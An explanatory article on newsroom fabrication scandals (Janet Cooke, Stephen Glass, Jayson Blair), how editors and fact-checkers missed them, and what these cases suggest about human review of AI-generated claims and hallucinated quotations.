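# Newsroom fabrication scandals and what they teach about human review of AI-generated claims

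## How newsrooms check claims and what human review of AI output involves

In journalism, a fabrication scandal occurs when a news organisation is found to have published invented people, events or quotations as fact. The best-documented cases start with one at The Washington Post in 1980. By 2026, news organisations had also published fabricated quotations generated by AI models.

Editors rarely witness the events or interviews in a story, so they judge it from its text and whatever else the writer gives them. A person who approves an AI model's output has much the same limitation, and can learn from several decades of recorded newsroom failures. The unit of checking is the claim, a single checkable statement such as a quotation, number, date or citation. Human review means that a person examines AI output before anyone uses it and has the power to change or stop it.

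### One article, from reporter to reader

A reporter is usually the only person at the paper who goes to the meeting, makes the calls and reads the documents. The reporter hands in the text but keeps the notes and recordings unless somebody asks for them.

The assigning editor commissions the story, discusses it with the reporter and reads the draft for holes in the sourcing or logic. This editor knows the text and the reporter's account of how it came together, but did not hear the interviews. The copy editor reads the story later, with less time, and checks grammar, style and facts that can be looked up on a map or in a directory. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018), a survey for a journalism programme at MIT, reports that copy editors at some publications also compare facts with written sources, but don't typically phone the people in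 the story.

Some stories also go to a lawyer, though many journalists cannot afford one, according to the Reporters Committee's *A Reporter’s Guide to Pre-Publication Review*. The lawyer assesses whether a sentence could damage an identifiable person's reputation, how likely that person is to sue, and whether the reporter gave them a chance to respond. This review is not a fact-check. Drawing on his time as the first in-house newsroom lawyer at The Wall Street Journal, Tofel (2022) writes in *Elements of Nonprofit News Management Chapter 5* that the lawyer may query a pivotal fact but by and large has to assume that the reporter got the facts right, because checking them all would cost too much.

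An editor then approves the story, and the paper publishes it. For many articles, this is the first time that anyone besides the reporter who was at the events can read the full text. Some of those people complain, and the paper prints a correction. *Preserving Our Readers' Trust* (2005), by an internal committee at The New York Times, reported almost 3,200 corrections for the previous year. Because invented sources can't complain, corrections are a much better guide to a newsroom's mistakes than to its fabrications.

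### The newspaper system and the magazine system

In the newspaper system, the writer answers for the facts. The committee at The New York Times wanted management to state that writers are accountable for every fact, their editors for overall accuracy and fairness, and copy editors for error-prone details "as time allows". It wanted this stated because many people in the newsroom still believed that checking was somebody else's job. The committee also encouraged reporters to check facts and quotations with their sources before publication. This is a good way to catch misunderstandings, but it doesn't stop a dishonest reporter, because the reporter is the one who contacts the sources.

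Editors in this system mostly do plausibility reading, which means judging whether a text sounds right without consulting anything outside it. Many of the editors who spoke to Borel and colleagues called this a "sniff test" or "gut check", and looked up a fact only if it clashed with their experience. At some of these outlets, only one editor reads each story. This is single-reviewer sign-off, where one person's approval is enough to release a text or allow an action.

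The magazine system adds a fact-checker, someone other than the writer who verifies the claims before publication. A 2003 Slate explainer describes the routine. The writer annotates the copy to show where each fact came from, then submits a list of sources with contact details and documents. The strictest magazines ask for primary sources and don't accept other people's articles as proof. Nieman Storyboard (2025) advises writers to add the notes while drafting, so that the checker can trace each one to its source. The checker goes through the piece line by line. At The New Yorker, checkers review every word, including captions, poems and fiction, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

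Full checking is slow. Discover magazine's targets, collected by Borel and colleagues, ranged from three to four hours for a 235-word item to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature. No daily paper could work at that pace. Even Der Spiegel, with a checking department of 70 people in 2017, sometimes had about 30 minutes for an online article, according to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*. Many outlets therefore mix the two approaches, checking news lightly and long or legally risky features in full. Of the 81 editors of science coverage who completed the 2018 survey, 34 percent said designated fact-checkers did the checking and 15 percent said copy editors did. Most of the rest left it to writers, editors or both. Those figures are old and cover one specialism, and they showed a trend towards fewer checks. George Johnson, a veteran science writer, compared the older process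 to a series of nets and told the researchers that it had "collapsed to one or two".

A short paragraph of local news, made up for the purpose, shows where the systems part:

> The county closed the Mill Street bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two of its 14 steel beams. About 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day. "I held my breath every time a truck went by," said Ellen Marsh, 61, who runs a bakery on the east bank.

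There are about ten claims here. At a newspaper, the assigning editor might ask where the 9,000 came from, hear "the county's traffic count" and move on. The copy editor checks a map to confirm the bridge's name and that the river there has an east bank. No lawyer reads it. If the reporter miscopied the number of beams, the county engineer may call the next morning and get a correction. Nobody has spoken to Ellen Marsh, and the editors have no reason to call her because a bakery owner near a bad bridge sounds plausible.

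At a magazine, the checker opens the inspection report and counts the beams. The checker might also find that the traffic count is ten years old. Then the checker phones Marsh to ask her age, where the bakery is and whether the trucks frightened her. Her exact words are harder to verify. Slate reported that magazine checkers do not verify quotations word for word, and Borel and colleagues found that some outlets let checkers read quotations back to sources while others could fire a checker for doing so. A recording, if one exists, would show what she said.

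Much also depends on how the checker got Marsh's phone number. Evidence is independent if the reviewer gets it from a source other than the author or model being checked. A number from the bakery's listing is independent. One from the writer's source list is not fully independent, since a dishonest writer can list a friend's number, and the writer's typed notes are not independent at all. In the standard magazine procedure, the checker compares each claim with the journalist's own source material, and finds new sources or repeats interviews only in some cases. This procedure therefore catches careless errors well, but how well it catches fraud depends on how often checkers look beyond the journalist's material.

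### Fabrication, honest error and hallucination

Fabrication is content that its author presents as fact but knows is invented. In the American Copy Editors Society's *Telling the Truth and Nothing But* (2013), fabrication includes inventing sources, quoting people the journalist never interviewed and describing scenes the journalist only pretends to have seen. An honest error is also false, but its author believes it, as when a reporter wrote 14 beams and the report had 24.

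Hallucination, the third source of false sentences, is when an AI model states a false claim as if it were true. The term implies nothing about intent. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that this makes hallucination a separate kind of misinformation, because most existing remedies assume a communicator with beliefs or motives. An editor can ask to see a reporter's notebook and can fire a reporter who lies, which may deter others, but a model that invents a quotation has no notebook to check and can't be deterred by the threat of dismissal.

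In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation of how a program can produce a fluent quotation that nobody said. They start with a small test, in which they asked an open-source model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text which strings of words are likely. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under conditions that training tends to produce, a model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid if it were used as a classifier. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model will inevitably misjudge some statements,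 and so it will also generate errors. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will probably hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays.

Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but the second part of the argument is that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, more than the zero for admitting ignorance.

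The same reasoning applies to quotations. Like a person's birthday, what a mayor told a reporter can't be worked out from general patterns in language. But thousands of articles show how mayors talk, so a model can write a quotation that sounds like a mayor even when it has no actual words to report.

Some of a model's uncertainty can be detected inside the model, but readers can't see it in the finished text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning their confidence roughly tracks how often they are right. Error rates also vary widely by subject. Shao mentions a test on science topics with broad consensus in which only 0.6 percent of ChatGPT's references were hallucinated, but a local council meeting is a very different kind of subject.

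Searching the web is of limited help in catching fabrication. *Catching fabrication in stories requires attention to detail* (Berendzen, 2013) cites a retired New York Times editor who said the internet had made plagiarists easier to catch, but not fabulists. A search can find the text a plagiarist copied, but an invented quotation has no original to find. Most real quotations from private interviews can't be found online either, so an empty search result proves little.

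### Human review as people now practise it

In January 2026, Cleveland's Plain Dealer and its website Cleveland.com set up an "AI rewrite desk". Reporters send in their material, an AI tool turns it into a story, and an editor checks the facts, as described in Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). The draft then goes back to the reporter for a last look before publication, and the paper has used the tool mostly for short, simple stories from the suburbs, according to Business Report (2026). Each story carries a note that staff reviewed it, reproduced in SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn’t Human*, but "reviewed" could mean anything from a quick read to a phone call to every source.

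*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a human check every one. The reporter's final check is the valuable part of this design, because the reporter was there. Trattner observes that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. Anyone else has to do much more. If those 200 stories were all 235-word items and each got Discover's three-hour check, the job would take 600 hours a day, or 75 people working eight-hour shifts.

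Abridged, a local news site run by the public broadcaster PBS KVIE, does not let generative AI write any of its copy (Lillis, 2026, *A human being wrote this*). The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* collects accounts from 20 media managers who are reshaping their workflows while human oversight comes under growing pressure.

In research work, the model typically returns a summary with citations, and the reviewer can open each one. The reviewer has to check both that the cited work exists and that it supports the sentence, and a hurried reviewer may stop after the first check. In coding, the reviewer reads the proposed change and runs tests. This gives programmers an advantage over editors, because test results are evidence from outside the text. The advantage shrinks if the same model wrote the tests, since the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code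 and the tests.

Lisa McLendon, who teaches editing at the University of Kansas, argued in Poynter (2023) that editors would have to verify things they had once trusted the writer on, starting with whether a source exists. ChatGPT had just written her a basketball report with an opera singer on one of the teams. An editor reading for plausibility would catch the opera singer but not Ellen Marsh.

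None of the reviewers in these settings witnessed what the text reports. They also have less time than a careful author would have needed to write it, because people usually use the tool to save that time. And people tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, which psychologists call automation bias.

Four questions help compare a reporter's invention with a model's. The first is what reviewers checked, since they may have confirmed the spelling of Marsh's name without confirming that she existed. The second is whether their evidence was independent or came from the author. The third is who noticed the error, because if a rival or a reader found it, the newsroom's own checks had missed it. The fourth is what the institution changed afterwards. A rule that checkers must find sources' phone numbers themselves applies to every later story, whereas dismissing a reporter removes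 only one author.

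## Janet Cooke and Stephen Glass: checks that relied on the writer's own evidence

On Sunday 28 September 1980, The Washington Post ran a front-page story called "Jimmy's World" about an eight-year-old heroin addict. Its author, Janet Cooke, was 26 and had joined the paper that January. She had made the boy up. The story won a Pulitzer Prize the following April, and the Post gave the prize back two days later.

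The paper's ombudsman, Bill Green, investigated. An ombudsman examines complaints about a publication's work independently of its editors. Green interviewed almost everyone involved and reconstructed the affair within days in *The Players* (Green, 1981). Cooke refused to see him, so her words in his account come from her colleagues' memories.

### How "Jimmy's World" got into the paper

Cooke's story began as a real assignment from her first editor, Vivian Aplin-Brownlee, who asked her to look into a new type of heroin said to ulcerate the skin. Cooke collected 145 pages of notes and two hours of taped interviews with social workers and drug experts, and took them to Milton Coleman, the city editor. When she mentioned an eight-year-old addict, Coleman told her that was the story and it belonged on the front page. She failed to find the boy, but a week later said she had found a different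 one.

Coleman told Cooke that she could promise the boy's mother anonymity, and he did not ask for the mother's name or address. By Coleman's account, the managing editor, Howard Simons, told Cooke to give the child's identity to Coleman, adding half jokingly that he didn't want to know it himself. Coleman knew only a school, a general neighbourhood and a first name, "Tyrone", which he had seen in a memo. Newsroom gossip turned these details into a belief that Coleman knew who the child was, and reporters with doubts were still being told so the next February. No editor heard a surname or a street until the day before Cooke resigned.

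The memo, Cooke's first draft, ran to 13 and a half pages and included an eight-foot plaid sofa, a rubber plant and the boy's Izod T-shirt. Coleman found it convincing, but it was only more of Cooke's own writing, and she could have invented these details as easily as the boy. He made one check that did not depend on her, by asking someone who knew about heroin whether she had described an injection correctly, and she had. This confirmed only that Cooke knew how people inject heroin, which she could have learned from her interviews with drug experts.

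The legal review made the story harder to check. The Post's lawyer suggested changing "Atlanta" to "the South" and cutting a mention of public housing, in case somebody traced the family. Bob Woodward, who ran the local news section, separated stories that risked libel or criminal charges from the rest, and he put this one with the rest because it named nobody. The promise of anonymity therefore kept editors from checking the family and lowered their scrutiny of the story.

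Ben Bradlee, the executive editor, read the story that week and thought it was terrific. Coleman told Green that he had believed the "extra eyes of the backup system would catch anything that I missed". He now thought the other editors "took it for granted that Coleman should know". Several senior people had approved the story, but all of them relied on Cooke's word, and each took some comfort from the others' approval.

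### The doubts and the call to Vassar

Washington police searched for Jimmy for 17 days and found nothing. At first the mayor announced that the city knew the boy and was treating him. The claim was wrong, but it reassured Bradlee and Simons.

Some of Cooke's colleagues had better information. Courtland Milloy, a reporter, spent seven hours driving with her in search of a second child addict. When he drove through the area where Jimmy supposedly lived, she couldn't tell him whether the house was to the left, to the right or behind them. Milloy told Coleman, who wondered if Milloy was jealous. Aplin-Brownlee also told Coleman that she had never believed the story, because she thought no dealer would inject a child in front of a reporter. Cooke's flatmate, Elsa Walsh, had the strongest evidence. She had once looked through Cooke's notes and found nothing about Jimmy, but did not tell an editor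 until the story was collapsing.

About three weeks after publication, Simons told Coleman to go with Cooke and find the boy. Before they went, Cooke said she had been to the house and the family had moved to Baltimore. Coleman was furious. Simons had his first misgivings but did nothing more, asking, "How do you prove a negative?" Jonathan Neumann, another reporter, recalled that a couple of dozen people had discussed whether the paper should enter the story for prizes, but they did not go to the top editors because they couldn't prove anything. The burden of proof was now on the doubters, although nobody had ever required Cooke to show that Jimmy existed.

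Winning the prize led to Cooke's exposure. On 13 April 1981, editors at The Toledo Blade, her previous paper, noticed that the Associated Press biography of her did not match their own information. They told the agency, which began asking questions, and the next afternoon the agency and Vassar College phoned the Post at almost the same moment. The biography came from a form on which Cooke had claimed a Vassar degree with honours, a master's from the University of Toledo, a spell at the Sorbonne and four foreign languages. Vassar's records showed that she had attended for one year. Nobody at the Post had checked the form, or even compared it with the résumé in its own files, which listed two foreign languages and did not mention the Sorbonne.

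Coleman took Cooke to a hotel bar and phoned Vassar from there. Cooke admitted that the degree was false but insisted that Jimmy was real. Bradlee then asked who the boy was, and she gave a full name and a street. Coleman drove her there, but she could not identify the house. Meanwhile, Woodward and two colleagues read her notes for the first time and found "echoes" of the story but no interview with a child addict. Cooke confessed that night to David Maraniss, an editor she trusted, and resigned the next day. The Pulitzer for feature writing went to Teresa Carpenter instead, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for that year.

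### "Hack Heaven"

Cooke had not forged any notes about Jimmy, so an editor who asked to see them before publication would have had good reason to stop the story. Stephen Glass prepared for that request. He worked at The New Republic, a Washington political magazine, and had been one of its fact-checkers. "I knew how the system worked," he says in CBS News' *Stephen Glass*.

Glass later applied to become a lawyer in California. According to the Supreme Court of California's *In re Glass* (2014), Joseph Landau, a former checker, testified in the case that Glass was known for superior accuracy because his notes were so thorough. Glass often rushed the checking by leaving it to the last minute. When he couldn't support a fact, he would promise to phone the source and soon came back with confirmation, which Landau said had strengthened his belief that the checking worked. Charles Lane, the magazine's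 editor, said in CBS News' *Writer Fabricated 27 of 41 Stories* that in other cases Glass told checkers his sources had asked not to be called back.

"Hack Heaven" appeared in the issue dated 18 May 1998. It was about Ian Restil, a 15-year-old who broke into the computers of Jukt Micronics, a Californian software firm, and posted its employees' salaries online. In the story, the firm then hired him through an agent for hackers. Adam Penenberg, who covered technology for Forbes magazine's website, Forbes Digital Tool, wanted to write a follow-up. He says in Robertson (1998), *Shattered Glass at The New Republic*, that he assumed the story was true and that he had missed it.

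Penenberg first typed Jukt Micronics into several search engines and found no website, which was odd for a large software firm. He also tried a trade association and California's tax and company records. Penenberg (1998), *lies, damned lies, and fiction*, lists these searches along with calls to police forces, radio stations and federal agencies. None of them could confirm anything. A search of Lexis-Nexis, a large news database, produced one reference to the company, which was Glass's article.

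Forbes put its full findings to Lane on Friday 8 May, according to Penenberg (1998), *Forbes smokes out fake New Republic story on hackers*. At Lane's request, Glass had provided a list of contact details for the people in the story. Calls reached voicemail, sometimes with voices that seemed altered, and an email to the young hacker brought strange replies. Glass also produced a website for Jukt Micronics, but Lane doubted that a Silicon Valley company would host its site on AOL's pages for ordinary members. The company's phone number was for a mobile phone owned by Glass's brother, who also posed as a source.

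These oddities made Lane suspicious, but he was still examining things that Glass had given him. He demanded to see where the hackers had held their conference. Glass took him to a building in Bethesda, Maryland, that he himself had never entered, and someone who worked there told them no such event had taken place. Lane suspended Glass. The next day, he confronted Glass with the evidence about his brother, and Glass admitted that he had invented the article, so Lane fired him.

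### Why the notes passed and the phone calls failed

The table compares the support that Glass offered for each main claim with what Forbes and Lane found elsewhere.

| Claim in "Hack Heaven" | Support that Glass controlled | Outside check and result |
|---|---|---|
| Jukt Micronics is a big Californian software firm | Website, phone number | State tax office: it never paid tax. Secretary of state: no record of it. No listing under any of California's 15 area codes |
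| Ian Restil, 15, hacked the firm | Email address, angry emails | Forbes found no trace of him |
| An agent represents hackers | Contact details, notes | Penenberg's hacker contacts had not heard of such agents |
| The National Assembly of Hackers met in Bethesda | Newsletter, voicemail | No hacker knew of the group. A worker in the building denied that the event took place |
| Nevada officials ran radio adverts against hiring hackers | Notes | Las Vegas police, the highway patrol, the attorney general's office and four large radio stations knew nothing of them |
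| A joint police centre covers 18 states | Notes | The Justice Department, the FBI and police in two states had never heard of it |
| 21 states are considering a Uniform Computer Security Act | Notes | The national body for uniform state laws had no knowledge of it |

A checker who compared the article with the middle column would have passed every row, because the same person had written both. Such a comparison tests whether the text matches the writer's material, so it is evidence that the text is true only when that material is genuine.

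A check is informative only if an invented story is less likely to pass it than a true one. Comparing a story with its notes catches careless mistakes, but it can favour a reporter who invents deliberately. Suppose that 10 in 100 true stories don't fully match their notes, because honest reporters lose pages and scribble. A fabricator who writes the notes to fit the story can match every time. Landau testified that Glass's tidy notes had this effect, earning him more trust than his colleagues received.

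The check that "Hack Heaven" passed before publication may have been weaker than it appears in the table. The Supreme Court of California found that Glass forged the notes, business cards, newsletters, voicemail and website for the article in one night, after Lane had challenged him. The website included a letter complaining about the published article. Jason Zengerle, who had checked the article, told Poynter that he wished he had pressed Glass "on stuff, not taken his word for things".

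The same problem can arise with any form of evidence. Claas Relotius of Der Spiegel later used forged emails, and the citations an AI model attaches to its answer are also the author's own evidence until somebody looks them up.

### The count, and what each publication changed

Lane and his staff then carried out a back-catalogue review, which means rechecking everything an author or system has produced after one serious failure is found. Rosin (2014) recalls in *Hello, My Name Is Stephen Glass, and I’m Sorry* that they underlined confirmed statements in blue, false ones in red and unconfirmable ones in pencil. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Magazine Apologizes for Fabricated Articles*, the magazine had already acknowledged that three articles and part of a fourth were false, and the review found 23 more, for a total of 27 of the 41 articles it counted. About six of the 27 were entirely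 or almost entirely invented.

This count was too low, partly because the review still relied on Glass. Lane sent his list of suspicious passages to Glass's lawyer, and Glass was to confirm the findings he accepted. Glass denied fabrications in four articles that did contain them, and Lane had not suspected another four. Lane learned of all eight only through Glass's application to the California bar, more than a decade later. Glass blamed his distress at the time for the omissions. He eventually testified that "all but a handful" of his articles for the magazine contained fabrications; the court counted 42 articles in all. Poynter puts the number with fabrications there at 36 or more. A separate figure of 42 in Poynter (2014) comes from a filing by Glass's lawyers and covers his work for several publications.

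Those other publications had to review his work too. An editor at George magazine said a profile by Glass "blew apart like a dandelion in a strong wind" when he investigated it. Harper's eventually retracted an article that was at least 71 percent fake, according to iMediaEthics' *Harper's Issues its First Retraction*.

The New Republic took more than two dozen stories off its website and posted an apology, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *through a glass darkly*. Its editors said they would strengthen fact-checking where possible, but Commonweal quotes them as seeing little defence against "systematic and intentional deceptions". The main weakness, reliance on the writer's own evidence, seems to have remained. In a later exchange in The American Prospect, one writer was surprised to learn that the magazine's checkers still compared quotations with the writer's notes and did not call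 the person quoted. The reply was that most magazines do the same, because people who hear their words read back often try to withdraw the revealing parts, and that checkers should instead confirm that the people exist. This is a sensible compromise and would have exposed Ian Restil as an invention, although it would miss made-up quotations from a real person.

At the Post, Green recommended thorough checks on the credentials of new staff. He also argued that a reporter's promise of confidentiality should not bind the supervising editor, and that the paper should drop a story if the reporter would not name the source to the editor. But a name helps only if the editor then uses it to find the person. When Bradlee finally demanded Jimmy's identity, Cooke supplied invented names for the boy, his mother and her boyfriend.

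Green could only recommend changes. Within days of Cooke's confession, Bradlee told him that he was not yet sure how to prevent another betrayal. More than twenty years later, in WNYC's *janet cookes legacy*, the presenter Brooke Gladstone said Cooke's legacy should have been better checks on résumés and confidential sources.

### Whether any system could have stopped them

Editors at both publications offered much the same defence. "There is no system to protect you from a pathological liar," Bradlee told Green, adding that a paper with such a system would never make a deadline. Lane told Robertson that "fact-checking is not a defense against a systematic deception of this kind".

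The Post's editors had time to check "Jimmy's World", so deadline pressure does not explain why they didn't. Cooke had weeks to report the story, and the editors had a second draft nine days before publication. When they later asked for an address and opened her notebooks, the check took one evening. They also had the power to ask earlier. Simons said that an editor could always demand a source's name and reject the story if the reporter refused. Green concluded that the system "failed because it wasn't used, not because it is faulty".

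That verdict is harder to apply to The New Republic, where checkers used the system and Glass still got through it for almost two years. Lane's defence is right about checks against a writer's own material. But Poynter reports that Penenberg read "Hack Heaven" on a Tuesday, and Forbes published its exposé that Sunday. The first warning came from a search engine, and a call to the secretary of state would have given any checker strong grounds to stop the article. Penenberg said his editors would have asked which city the firm was in and whether it was publicly traded.

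Other newsrooms' confidence that they would have caught Glass deserves some scepticism. Mother Jones' *Half Full of It* (1998) admits that the magazine's staff told themselves "it never would have happened here", though they had commissioned a story from him for that same issue. He never delivered it, so their fact-checkers never had to check his work.

The speed of the Forbes investigation also makes outside checking look a little more effective than it is. "Hack Heaven" was unusually easy to disprove because it named a company, a law and several organisations that should all have left public records. Penenberg also knew the subject. Glass's earlier inventions had survived complaints from real people. When a representative of the actor Alec Baldwin disputed one article, Glass rejected the complaint in the magazine's pages and the matter seemed settled in his favour. Rosin recalls that Lane's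 predecessor, Michael Kelly, once wrote to a source who had challenged Glass's facts, accused the source of lying and demanded an apology.

Zengerle told Poynter that colleagues also did not look harder because, on a staff of only 10 or 15 people, "you would have had to accuse him of fraud". Coleman had faced the same difficulty at the Post. He recalled Simons warning him that even a hint of disbelief could destroy Cooke's trust. A routine outside check avoids this problem, because a checker who phones every company in every article is not accusing anyone. The Blade's editors and Penenberg were working on their own stories and needed facts they could stand behind; they had not set out to catch a liar.

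Outsiders are much less able to check a small invention attributed to an unnamed source. Glass's first known fabrication, in June 1996, was a quotation from an unnamed source who mocked a congressman as a "super hall monitor". No reader or rival could have looked that up, but his editor could have asked who said it, found that person's number independently and called.

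## Jayson Blair at The New York Times: warnings that did not reach the people who could act

Jayson Blair, a reporter at The New York Times, spent about six months filing stories from places he had not visited and quoting people he had not met. He resigned on 1 May 2003, aged 27, and ten days later the paper published its own investigation. According to the Associated Press's *NY Times says former reporter committed journalistic fraud* (2003), the investigators found problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he had written since he began getting national assignments in October 2002.

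Blair had copied some passages from other news organisations and invented others. Many of his stories also carried a false dateline, the place name at the top showing where the reporter was. Under a dateline from Palestine, West Virginia, he described the father of Jessica Lynch, an American soldier captured in Iraq, choking up on a porch that overlooked tobacco fields and cattle pastures. The porch has no such view, and nobody in the family remembered talking to him. The Times also found no evidence that he had attended a church service he reported on in Cleveland, and traced at least six passages in that story to other news sources.

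Unlike Stephen Glass, who invented many of his characters, Blair mostly wrote about real people in some of the most heavily covered stories of the year, so many of his false articles had a witness who could have contradicted them. The paper also had his expense claims, and a year earlier one of its senior editors had tried to stop him from writing for it.

### The complaint from San Antonio

On 26 April 2003 the Times ran Blair's front-page story about Juanita Anguiano of Los Fresnos, Texas, whose son was missing in Iraq. According to Mnookin (2004), Robert Rivard, the editor of the San Antonio Express-News, noticed similarities to a story his own paper had printed eight days before. Macarena Hernandez, who had written that story, recognised whole passages. She knew Blair because they had been interns together at the Times.

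On Monday Hernandez phoned the Times recruiter who had hired them both, and the complaint went to the managing editor, Gerald Boyd. Jim Roberts, the national editor, called Blair, who said he had mixed up his notes. Blair told Hernandez that the quotations might match because Anguiano's daughter had translated for him, but Hernandez knew that Anguiano spoke English.

Blair came to New York the next day with notebooks that he said contained his notes from Los Fresnos. The editors also wanted expense reports to prove that he had been to Texas, and on Thursday he resigned instead of producing them. That afternoon Jacques Steinberg, who covered newspapers for the Times, reached Anguiano as she was about to leave for her son's funeral. He asked her several times whether Blair had visited her, and she said he had not. She had not known about the article until Steinberg called.

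The call could have come sooner, but reporters and editors still thought they were dealing with plagiarism. Steinberg said it was "a completely alien thought" that a colleague would put a dateline on a story without going there. The plagiarism made this story easier to expose than a purely invented one, because Hernandez could recognise her own sentences.

Boyd then ordered a review of Blair's past stories, starting with the national ones. The Independent reports that the team had five reporters, two researchers and three editors. They phoned the people in the stories and compared Blair's records with his supposed travels. On the Monday evening they had about six suspect stories. After working through the night, Steinberg and a colleague, David Barstow, had more than 30. After publishing the results, the paper turned to more than 600 earlier articles and asked readers to report any problems,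 according to RFE/RL (2003).

### Landman's warning and the moves between desks

Jonathan Landman ran the metropolitan desk, where Blair had spent much of his time at the paper. An internal inquiry later concluded that "Blair committed more mistakes than anyone else on metro", as quoted by Journal-isms' *Radio-Television News Directors Association*. American Journalism Review reports that in April 2002 Landman sent a memo urging colleagues to "stop Jayson from writing for the Times" immediately.

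This warning had some effect at first. Blair learned that he could lose his job and took a short leave. When he returned, his editors put him on what they called a "tough love" regime, and his work became more accurate. He moved to the sports desk, and in October the paper sent him to Washington to help cover the sniper shootings. Nobody told the Washington bureau's editors about the concerns in New York, according to PBS NewsHour's *New York Times*, a discussion broadcast the day after the investigation appeared.

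Blair worked in at least four parts of the organisation, including the internship programme. Each move gave him supervisors who knew less about his record than the previous ones. Landman could supervise him closely on the metropolitan desk, but he did not run the national desk, and his warning was of little use unless it reached Blair's next supervisors.

An essay in Nieman Reports, a Harvard-based journalism magazine, points out that the improvement in Blair's copy restored his editors' confidence and so gave him more opportunities to deceive them. Corrections can become less frequent because a reporter is taking more care or because nobody who knows the truth has complained. Howell Raines, the executive editor, told the investigators that corrections were a poor guide to Blair's progress, since some were for captions or misspellings. He had a point, but so many corrections were still a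 good reason to phone some of Blair's sources.

On 30 October 2002 Blair reported that federal authorities had cut short the questioning of a sniper suspect, John Muhammad, perhaps just as he was ready to confess. He attributed this to five unnamed law enforcement sources, and no editor asked who they were before publication. Twenty-one years earlier, Bill Green had recommended that editors at The Washington Post drop a story if the reporter would not name the source to them. Officials later told the Times that the conversation with Muhammad had covered minor matters, such as arranging a shower. A federal prosecutor had complained about Blair's sniper coverage, but the complaints led to no action.

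Some people at the paper kept their doubts to themselves. Mnookin reports that desk editors were not speaking to one another and that some feared Raines's temper. Landman said he had also held back earlier, when Blair was promoted to the full-time staff. Blair is black and had joined through a programme to make the newsroom more diverse. Landman believed race had decided the promotion and said he had "backed off a bit more" than he otherwise would have. The inquiry accepted that diversity had played a part but called it "simplistic" to blame the fraud on it. Glass, who is white, had also kept his editors' trust despite repeated complaints, which supports the inquiry's view.

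### Receipts from Brooklyn

Blair's expense claims contradicted his datelines. He claimed for a meal in Washington with a receipt from a Brooklyn restaurant. The Mail & Guardian reports that he submitted several Brooklyn receipts for days he was supposed to be in Washington, and that his cellphone records placed him in New York when he filed many of the sniper stories.

Nieman Reports explains that an administrative assistant reviewed Blair's expense claims, rather than an editor who knew his assignments. The assistant could check that a receipt matched the sum claimed, but would have needed to know that Blair was meant to be in another city that day to notice that a Brooklyn lunch was impossible.

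Phone calls didn't reveal Blair's location either, because he could answer his editors on a mobile phone from any city. Investigators saw signs that he had even emailed Roberts from another floor of the Times building about his progress on an assignment.

The Nieman Reports essay draws on British sociologist Barry Turner's study of 84 accidents, which found that important details were often buried in irrelevant information. This probably explains much of the failure. Nearly all receipts at a large newspaper are legitimate, so an editor who compared every one with a dateline would spend a lot of time finding nothing. But a newsroom could check a few trips at random. Receipts are also better evidence than the notebooks Blair brought to New York because the restaurants printed their own addresses on them, although he chose which ones to submit.

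### Why the people in the stories kept quiet

The Times listed "few complaints from the subjects" of Blair's articles among its reasons for not catching him. But according to Geneva Overholser, a former newspaper editor who took part in the PBS discussion, people from Kent State University called the sports desk to complain about his work and said they never got a reply.

Others didn't know whom to call, according to Susan Tifft, who co-wrote a history of the family that owns the Times and spoke in PBS NewsHour's *Policing Papers*. WNYC Studios' *Janet Cooke's Legacy* includes the recorded greeting on the paper's comment line, which told callers with a correction that "we will try to reply". Some people, like Anguiano, didn't know there was anything to complain about.

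An association of newspaper editors asked 3,000 readers why people might not report an obvious error. Journal-isms' *Jayson Blair Defiant in First Full-Scale Interview* lists the reasons given by readers who had stayed silent themselves. Some doubted that newspapers cared, thought reporting an error would take too long, or assumed that such an obvious mistake would be fixed anyway. Others thought the inaccuracy was deliberate and normal, because they believed journalists exaggerate to improve a story.

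Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, measured how much newspapers miss when they wait for complaints. His team took 4,800 consecutive local articles from 14 American newspapers and, for each one, sent a questionnaire to the first person mentioned who had first-hand knowledge of the event. They collected all the stories from a paper before sending any questionnaires, so that reporters would not learn of the study and take extra care. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) describes the method.

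Maier's 2005 paper found errors in 61 percent of the 3,287 stories assessed, according to a table from the paper that Jonathan Stray reproduces on his website. That figure includes subjective complaints, such as a source's view that a quotation had too much emphasis. Nearly half of the stories contained at least one factual error, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, by Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, reports that when researchers repeated the study in Europe, sources found factual errors in 60 percent of Swiss stories and 52 percent of Italian ones, compared with 48 percent in the United States.

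Maier then looked at ten of the American papers to see how many factual errors they had corrected. Slate gives most of the figures.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Stories sent to a source | 3,600 |
| Stories that a source assessed | About 2,480 (69 percent) |
| Stories with at least one factual error | 1,220 |
| Sources who said they had asked for a correction | 130 |
| Flawed stories that the papers corrected | 23 |
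| Corrections that followed one of the 130 requests | 4 |

The papers corrected fewer than 2 percent of the flawed stories. Even asking made little difference, since about 3 percent of requests succeeded.

The study may exaggerate the problem, because most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title, and the researchers took the sources' word for what was wrong. Tillinghast had found in *Newspaper Errors* that reporters dispute most of the errors that sources claim. Maier reduced this difficulty in the corrections study by counting only "hard" errors, such as wrong names and addresses, which are less open to dispute.

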